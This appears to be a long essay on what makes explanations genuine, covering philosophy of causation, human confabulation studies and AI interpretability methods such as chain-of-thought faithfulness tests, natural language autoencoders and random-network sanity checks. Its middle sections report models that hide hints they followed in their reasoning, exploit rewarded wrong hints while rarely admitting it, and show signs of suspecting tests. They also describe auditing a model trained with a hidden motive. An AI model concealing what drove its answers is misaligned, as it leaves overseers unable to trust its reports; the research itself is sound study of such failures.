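Choosing variables also means choosing how much detail to give. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

Both answers pass Woodward's basic test, since Sophie would have ignored a green target, which is neither red nor scarlet. But she would have pecked at a crimson one. As Woodward explains in *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo calls red more proportional to the effect than scarlet, and even denies that the scarlet colour caused the peck. Woodward himself holds, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, that proportionality concerns how much of the full pattern of dependence a causal claim conveys. We can tell from "red" what Sophie would have done with any target, whereas "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she might not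 have pecked at a crimson one.

An explanation of a loan refusal can be too narrow or too broad. "Because she lives in Mill Road" is too narrow if Mill Road is one of many streets in district A, since she could move to another street there and still be refused. "Because of her address" is too broad, because it doesn't tell her which addresses would have been accepted.

Not everyone accepts proportionality as a condition on causes. Some philosophers have used it to argue that mental states can have effects even though brain states seem sufficient to cause those effects. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that this use of it is a mistake. But someone who rejects the condition can still think that "red" is the better explanation. The target's being scarlet may have caused the peck, but citing it would mislead people about whether other reds would also cause one.

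The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a wider dispute about whether more detail makes an explanation better. Elliott Sober thinks that adding low-level detail never makes an explanation worse. At most it "explains too much". Michael Strevens would start from the full physical story and remove or weaken whatever the outcome didn't need. For example, the exact speed of a rock affects how a window shatters, but a wide range of speeds would have shattered it, so an explanation of why it shattered can leave the exact speed out. The entry also offers a case against Sober. Smoking causes lung cancer through many different chemicals, and any one of them accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking accounts for most of them.

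### A record of every multiplication

The philosopher Peter Railton described an "ideal explanatory text" that would contain all the causes and laws relevant to an outcome. He thought that everyday explanations work by conveying part of this text. Nobody could write such a text for most events, but it is nearly possible for a neural network because, as Mueller notes, the network is itself a complete causal graph from input to output. A computer could print every multiplication that led to the answer 91.

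Such a record would contain no irrelevant factors like the birth control pills, because each multiplication in it is a real cause of the total it feeds into. But citing only real causes isn't enough for a good explanation. Like the complete deduction of the car's black smoke, the record doesn't pick out what made the difference, so it doesn't answer any why-question that anyone has asked. A model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each token, and reading them at one a second would take more than thirty years. A reader who finished would know only what happened on 27 + 64. Running the model again with something changed would produce a second record, but the reader would still have to work out which differences between the two mattered.

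Conveying part of the record does not always explain an outcome. Railton recognized that, on his account, the statement "the relevant ideal text contains more than 10² words" would count as explaining an atom's decay. Similarly, the model did more than a hundred multiplications, but that fact does not help explain why it answered 91.

Woodward argues that fine detail can stop mattering once we know certain coarser facts. If we know the temperature and pressure of a gas, the paths of its molecules tell us almost nothing more about how it will behave as a whole. This is his reply to critics, including Franklin-Hall and Weslake, who object that if good explanations answer many questions about what would have happened otherwise, the most detailed explanation will always be the best, because it answers the most. Woodward's standard would then seem to favour the record, since anyone willing to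 run the model each time could use its complete set of weights to answer every such question about it. The lender's model is an ideal case of Woodward's point. Once we know that an applicant lives in A, nothing else in the calculation could change the decision, so the explanation "she lives in district A" loses nothing by leaving out the multiplications.

*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* observes that proportionality counts against lossy compression, the use of a simpler description that carries less information about the effect. But in a language model, a great many internal changes will shift the probability of the next token at least slightly, so a summary short enough to read will usually have to leave out some real causes. Someone has to choose which ones to name.

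That choice can mislead even when everything in the summary is true. Suppose a different lender's model starts each applicant at 100 points, subtracts 60 for living in district A and 5 for a low income, and approves anyone with at least 40. A low-income applicant from district A gets 35 and is refused. She would have had 40 without the low income and 95 without the district, so both are real causes. If the lender tells her only about her income, it cites a real cause but hides the fact that she would have been approved with the same income outside district A.

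Knowing what the refusal is being compared with helps in choosing which cause to cite. Her income explains why the model refused her rather than a better-paid neighbour, and her district explains why it refused her rather than an equally poor applicant in district B. If she asks only "why?", the lender can pick whichever comparison suits it, so it is safer to give both causes and say how much each affected the decision.

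### Explanations without causes

Some philosophers think that not every explanation cites a cause. Marc Lange's example is a parent who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. The reason is that 23 isn't divisible by 3, and no intervention could change that. Another example is that nobody could walk through the city of Königsberg crossing each of its bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved this from how the bridges connected the parts of the city, without considering how anyone walks.

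Strevens replies that the mathematics in such cases represents facts about causes, such as how the layout of the bridges limits possible walks. This seems plausible for Königsberg, but it is harder to see what structure in the world would limit the strawberries in the same way.

Explanations of this kind apply to AI systems too. If a model can only approve or refuse, and three people apply, at least two of them must get the same decision. This explains why two decisions match, whatever goes on inside the model, but we still need causes to explain why the model refused two particular applicants.

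## When an AI system explains itself

The easiest way to find out why a model answered 91 is to ask it, and it will usually give a clear and sensible reply. People do the same when asked why they bought a particular car. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own behaviour for about half a century, and their experiments help show what a model's explanation of itself would need in order to be genuine.

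### Stockings and faces

In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

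Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements, and work out an explanation from general beliefs about why people do things. In another of their studies, which supports this, 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, some in copies with a description of a messy crib removed. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the effect. Students whose copies lacked the description predicted much the same when they saw it afterwards. It seems that an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported about themselves.

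*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found individual people explaining choices they had never made. The experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps mentioned in a later interview are included. The rest of the time, they gave reasons as confidently and in as much detail as they did for their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere or fluent report of reasons that did not produce the behaviour and that the reporter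 had no access to.

Critics have objected to the conclusions people draw from these studies, especially the stocking study. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with an effect measured across a group. Position influenced the shoppers as a whole, but nobody knows which shoppers it influenced, so some of those who denied it may have been right. The face experiment, intended partly as a repair, avoids this problem because the researchers knew which face each person had picked. Its designers, Johansson, Hall and colleagues, complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

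*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that the sceptics fail to identify the proper targets of introspection in the stocking case. A shopper who says that the right-hand pair felt softer may be accurately reporting how it felt, even if she doesn't know that its position made it feel that way. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished reporting what one was attending to during a task from explaining why one did it, which takes further inference.

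People may also draw on a mixture of sources. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2021 version of the choice experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface. Both internal evidence about the decision and misleading feedback influenced what participants reported, and the feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak. Even in the original experiment, some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. These experiments show that a confident, detailed explanation can be wrong without sounding any different from a correct one, but they don't show that people always make up their reasons.

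### Being right by luck

An older experiment raises a further difficulty. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Just under a third eventually said the swinging cord had helped.

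Maier showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. So the third of people who correctly credited the swinging cord may not have known what had helped them, and may have just picked whatever looked like a good explanation.

A genuine self-explanation has to meet two conditions:

1. It names what produced the output.
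2. The system gives it because that is what produced the output.

An AI system's explanation of its output can be a correct guess that doesn't depend on how the system produced it. Suppose a model carries the one when it adds 27 and 64, then writes "I carried the one" because its training text was full of people explaining addition that way. The explanation is true, but the model would have written the same thing if it had estimated the sum. To find out whether an explanation depends on the process, researchers would have to change the process and see whether the explanation changes with it.

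### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's account of its arithmetic with what they found inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and traced two parallel paths. One estimated from the numbers' approximate sizes that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5, and the two paths together gave 95.

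When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers didn't find it when they traced the model's computation. Their tracing relied on a stand-in model and may have missed something, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step. Still, the model's explanation left out both of the paths they found.

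This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating people's explanations, and to add by being rewarded for predicting the right digits, whatever method it used. Nothing in ordinary training makes the explanation match the method. The mismatch isn't inevitable, though. A language model's attention layers let it use activations from earlier tokens when it writes later ones, so the model could in principle have used some of its own working in its explanation.

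### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be a genuine explanation than one the model writes afterwards, because it can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether it does, and whether it includes everything important.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, the prompt contained a series of example questions with the options arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to answer (A) to a new question too, and to argue for it. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Normally, one model recognised this as a football phrase. When the pattern favoured "implausible", it answered that the eighteen was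 probably a yard line in American football. Biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. When the hint presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% and 19%.

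Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow these hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Hint experiments are persuasive because they include an intervention. Removing the hint changes the answer, so the hint made a difference, and reasoning that omits it is at best partly faithful. But the disclosure rate measures only the first of the two conditions. A model that mentioned every hint it received would score 100%, even if it attributed its answer to hints that had made no difference, as Maier's subjects did with the twirling weight. A better test would include such hints and check that the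 model doesn't attribute its answer to them.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rate of faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. Training a model to do well on tests with planted hints may not help much on other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

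*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Harry Mayne and colleagues, offers some more encouraging evidence. It found that a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do on related inputs, and that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model's behaviour, although helping prediction isn't enough to make an explanation genuine, as the lender's model and its 950 matching decisions showed.

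The latest commercial models are hard to compare because their makers don't test them in the same way. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had published some results but used different methods, and Google DeepMind had not reported such tests systematically in its safety reports.

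Sometimes a model answers without writing out any reasoning to check, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked to add 36 and 59. Anyone who wants an explanation has to ask for one afterwards or look at the model's activations.

### Turning activations into sentences

Several groups have trained language models to translate activations into English. The method that has attracted the most attention is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. Nobody knows the correct English description of an activation, so the researchers couldn't train a translator on correct examples. Instead they trained two modified copies of the model together, with the original model's weights fixed:

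1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation vector at one token in one layer.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vector closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that made this possible.

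The quantity to minimise is the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the original vector h and the vector AR(z) that the reconstructor produces from the description z. If the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), each number is off by 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

The researchers compare this error with that of a lazy reconstructor, which ignores the description and always produces the average activation:

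score = 1 − (error with descriptions) / (error of always guessing the average)

If the lazy reconstructor's error were 0.40 and the trained one's 0.08, the score would be 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training the two copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read pieces of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" where each piece ended. A penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to the style of those descriptions. Without these measures, the copies might have settled on a private code, since the objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or even related to the activation's meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them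 into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so it was probably relying on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The researchers' best evidence that the NLA's descriptions reflect something real comes from changing the model's activation. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and "carrots" to "cheese". They then fed both versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

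In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. The kind of tracing Lindsey and colleagues used supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. It also describes a game in which automated auditors looked for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared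 with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

But many statements in these descriptions are false. In the rabbit example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

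Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that between 76% and 93% of the claims made by the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA gave three different names, all wrong. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims increased and the writing got worse as reconstruction improved. But a second model that read only the descriptions could answer most multiple-choice questions about the text's topic, grammar and other features, so the descriptions contain a lot of information, though much of it is in false sentences.

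### Finding the right vector with a false sentence

A false description can help to reconstruct an activation accurately. Šekrst and Geld explain that the description only has to identify which activation to reconstruct, and a sentence can identify something without describing it correctly. For example, "the man drinking a martini" can direct someone to the right person at a party even if his glass contains water.

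Suppose the verbalizer receives an activation taken while the model is working out 27 + 64 and writes, "A sum whose answer ends in 1, and the model is carrying the one." The first half might give the reconstructor all the information it needs, in which case the second half could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Or the words "carrying the one" might help because they often appear near sums, and then the verbalizer would be rewarded for writing them even if the model had estimated. Either way, the score doesn't measure whether the model carried. Patching in a value from another sum could help settle whether it did, because patching changes what the model does.

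Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to count in the NLA's favour. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated subject. If a text is about Korean historical records, naming a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do better because they tend to be closer. The experiment also tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most and are the hardest to check.

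Zhang and Turner tested the same issue by varying the descriptions they used for the head start. Their results, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), suggest that reconstruction doesn't filter out false or implausible claims. NLAs with different starting descriptions reached similar reconstruction scores, although some made much less plausible claims than others. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore separately checks whether each claim in a description is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and a false claim can pass the second test.

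True and informative claims can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which can be pictured as arrows of length 1 pointing right, left, up and down. If the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right", its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true arrow, for an average of 2. Suppose the verbalizer then truthfully says that the arrow is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but guessing "right" now gives an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. No other arrow of length 1 does better, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

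Judging the claims directly helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones at the end of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. The judge could check claims only against the text, so it couldn't verify claims about the model's computation, such as "the model is carrying the one".

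### Would an outsider have guessed the same?

The students who had not read about the messy crib could predict what the readers would report about it. The same comparison is a good test of an activation translator. If another model can give the same answers from the input text alone, the answers are no evidence that the translator got any information from the activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) made this comparison for two methods older than the NLA. Both insert activations from a target model into a second model, which then answers questions about them. Patchscopes requires no extra training, while LIT trains the second model on such questions. In one task, the target model read the name of a country, and the second model had to name its currency. With Meta's Llama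 3.1, LIT averaged 64% accuracy over six such tasks, and Patchscopes 38%. A copy of Llama given only the text and the question also averaged 64%. With another model, Ministral, text alone gave better results than both methods.

These tasks can't show whether a translator reads the target's knowledge, because the second model can name each country's currency without the target's help. Li and colleagues therefore invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on their biographies. Both methods scored zero on questions about these people. Li and colleagues then reversed the setup and trained only the second model on the biographies. A translator that relied on the target's activations should have found nothing, but the second model answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question and the method. Its answers were presented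 as readings of the target's activations but came from its own training.

The NLA in the auditing game began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its verbalizer had the hidden motive somewhere in its own weights. It may have read the motive in the activations or supplied it from those weights. Either would be enough for an auditor who only wants to know that the motive exists. But an explanation that cites the motive for a particular output is correct only if the motive influenced that output.

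The comparison also depends on how capable the outsider is. Bazzani and Mossing had a small model, Qwen3-8B, guess such things as the native language of an essay's author. It guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, which suggests that the descriptions revealed information in the activations that the model couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was given only the essay and did better than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

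Karvonen and colleagues asked what caused a particular behaviour, which is closer to what people usually want to know. They collected odd model behaviour from realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, when asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

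Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this one would change the behaviour, sometimes from the conversation alone and sometimes with the addition of one of three tools for reading activations, including an NLA. None of the tools improved its predictions. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude could guess the causes in four of the NLA's published success stories from a description of the behaviour alone.

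Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This would make sense, because an activation records one run of the model, and whether the hint made a difference also depends on what the model does without it.

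### Training a model to describe itself

Researchers can perform those second runs and train a model on the results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned this way to predict in words what would happen if someone patched their activations or removed part of their input. A model learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it, even when the others were more capable. This result supports the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can draw on facts about its own workings that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

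*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in reading its own vectors follows from its design, because it already computes with vectors of that kind while a different model first has to learn to read them. On this interpretation, the advantage is not a sign of introspection in the psychologist's sense. This seems right, but a genuine self-explanation doesn't require that kind of introspection. It requires the report to depend on what happened inside the model, and reading its own vectors easily could help a model with that.

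Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour and the other's, using the same kind of data for both. Training helped, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanation, but the outside models in their comparison had no such training. The advantage may come from a model's familiarity with its own habits, which an outsider could learn from enough examples.

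A model's knowledge of its own habits is useful, but it isn't enough to genuinely explain a single output. A model that had learned "I usually estimate sums" would give that explanation even when it had remembered the answer. One way to test whether a model can report more than its habits is to insert a concept into its activations that neither the prompt nor those habits would suggest, then ask the model to name it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey in which models could sometimes name a concept he had inserted this way. Such a report depends on the model's internal state, but naming a concept is easier than explaining how it affected the answer.

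## Testing methods on networks where there is nothing to explain

Comparing a method with an outsider's guesses is one way to check whether it reads anything from a model's activations. Another is to run the method on something that has nothing in it to find. The best-known example comes from neuroscience, and Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* traces it to a poster at a brain-mapping conference in June 2009. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. A common kind of analysis still found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

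The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. A brain scan typically consists of about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. With a threshold of p < 0.001, about one test in a thousand comes out positive by chance, so 130,000 tests on pure noise should produce about 130 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below about 0.0000004. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and the salmon's apparent activity disappeared. They also found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had no correction.

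Anyone who knows the fish was dead can see that something was wrong with the analysis, even without understanding the statistics. A neural network with random weights can serve the same purpose, because it has not learned to do anything. Researchers can run their whole method on it, from recording activations to writing up the explanation. If the finding is no stronger on the trained network than on the random one, it is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

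### Maps that survive the loss of the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind, the gradient map, shows how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researchers randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each layer. Gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left.

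They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise these labels but can't learn anything general from them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. If someone retrained a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could hardly be about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

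The maps looked convincing because they mostly traced outlines. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained network, produced very similar pictures. People expect a bird's outline to matter to the answer "bird", so they readily accept a picture of that outline as an explanation of the answer.

Randomisation is a poor way to rank methods, though. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that maps of pure noise pass the test easily, since no two of them look alike. A faithful map may also change little when only the top layers are random. For example, if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, it cannot affect the output whatever the layers above them do. Guided Backpropagation even did better than several gradient methods at finding the regions that affected the output most when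 the researchers blurred them. The point about lower layers is weaker when every layer is random, but it is a good reason not to reject a method because of this test alone.

### Finding concepts in random language models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few units from a large collection. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a recognisable concept. They often have a language model describe what activates a unit, then test whether the description helps a model pick out the words that activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models,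 especially when the models were larger.

Scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks had been preserving information about which words were in the text. The trained networks contained more than that. In their later layers, units became less tied to particular tokens, while units from random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well capture things the network learned in training, and that their criticism is of the scores.

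Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to their starting values, and trained the rest. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what a model says. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic of their two setups, three of the four designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the activations fairly well.

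### Comparing a finding with a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these checks into a general significance test. Its first example is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations in each layer over the tokens, and looked for correlations with whether the review was favourable. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

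Correcting for the number of tests deals with the weak correlations. It doesn't help when an effect is too large to be luck but random networks show it too. For such cases, the proposal is to choose a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

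The researchers ran the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, tested on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers still stood out, and by much less than before.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that its first step assigns to tokens. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers increased it slightly. The trained layers therefore added some geographic information, but much of it was already in the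 embeddings.

The right networks for comparison depend on the claim. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, uses both untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and requires a finding to exceed the 95th percentile of the results from these networks. Shuffling the data would be too easy a test here, because physical quantities and the outputs of random networks both vary smoothly from place to place, while shuffled values do not.

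### How a probe can find a carry in a random network

Random networks do well in these comparisons because they preserve a lot of information about their inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that language models of the standard design give different texts different activations. This is true before training starts, and training preserves it. So anything that follows from the prompt can in principle be recovered from the activations of an untrained network, although a simple probe may not be able to recover it.

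A carry is simple enough for a probe to compute by itself. Suppose a random network receives "27 + 64 =" and its activations keep a separate trace of each digit. A probe can learn to weight the last digits by their values, add them, and predict a carry whenever the total is above 9.5. For 7 and 4 the total is 11, so it predicts a carry. For 20 + 61 the total is 1, so it doesn't. The probe could be right about every sum using information that really is in the network, even though the probe does the addition and the network doesn't.

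### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to go wrong. All of them could happen to someone studying how a model adds:

1. Estimation error. The data are limited or noisy, or the researcher forgot to correct for the number of tests. Someone who checks 1,000 neurons for a link with carrying, at the 5% level, should expect about 50 hits even if no neuron has anything to do with it.
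2. Poor fit, or misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind is bad. Someone who looks for numbers along a single straight line will do badly with a model that places them on circles, like the one Goodfire described.
3. Non-identifiability. Incompatible explanations fit equally well, for example because a network has two routes to the answer and either would be enough.
4. A measure that does not match the claim. The researcher measures whether a probe can read the carry, then reports that the model carries.

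The apparent brain activity in the dead salmon was an estimation error, and ordinary statistical care is enough to prevent such errors. Comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches between what a method measures and what researchers claim it shows, but they don't make an explanation identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this lack of identifiability as the deeper problem.

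Its broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a stand-in model and judge it by how well it answers questions about the original. Researchers would declare three things: which questions they are asking, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. An explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

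D measures mistakes, for instance as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The questions might be about what the model would answer after each of ten patches like those from 20 + 61 and 17 + 14. If the carrying account predicts four results correctly, its error is 0.6. If the estimating account predicts nine correctly, its error is 0.1, so it is the better explanation for these questions. The researchers should also report how uncertain these figures are and how well the same method does on random networks.

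This proposal is close to Woodward's idea that a good explanation tells people what would have happened if things had been different. It also gives some protection against a bad lot, because a high error for the best candidate suggests that all the candidates are poor. Researchers can still choose questions that suit their favourite account, and they only have to say what they chose so that readers can object. The proposal comes from the pragmatic view that no single explanation of a network is the correct one, but people who believe in one true algorithm could accept it too, because they also need evidence that identifies that algorithm.

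### Present but not used

Stating the question is especially helpful with probes. A probe's accuracy shows whether information can be read from the activations, but explaining the output usually requires knowing whether the output would have been different without that information.

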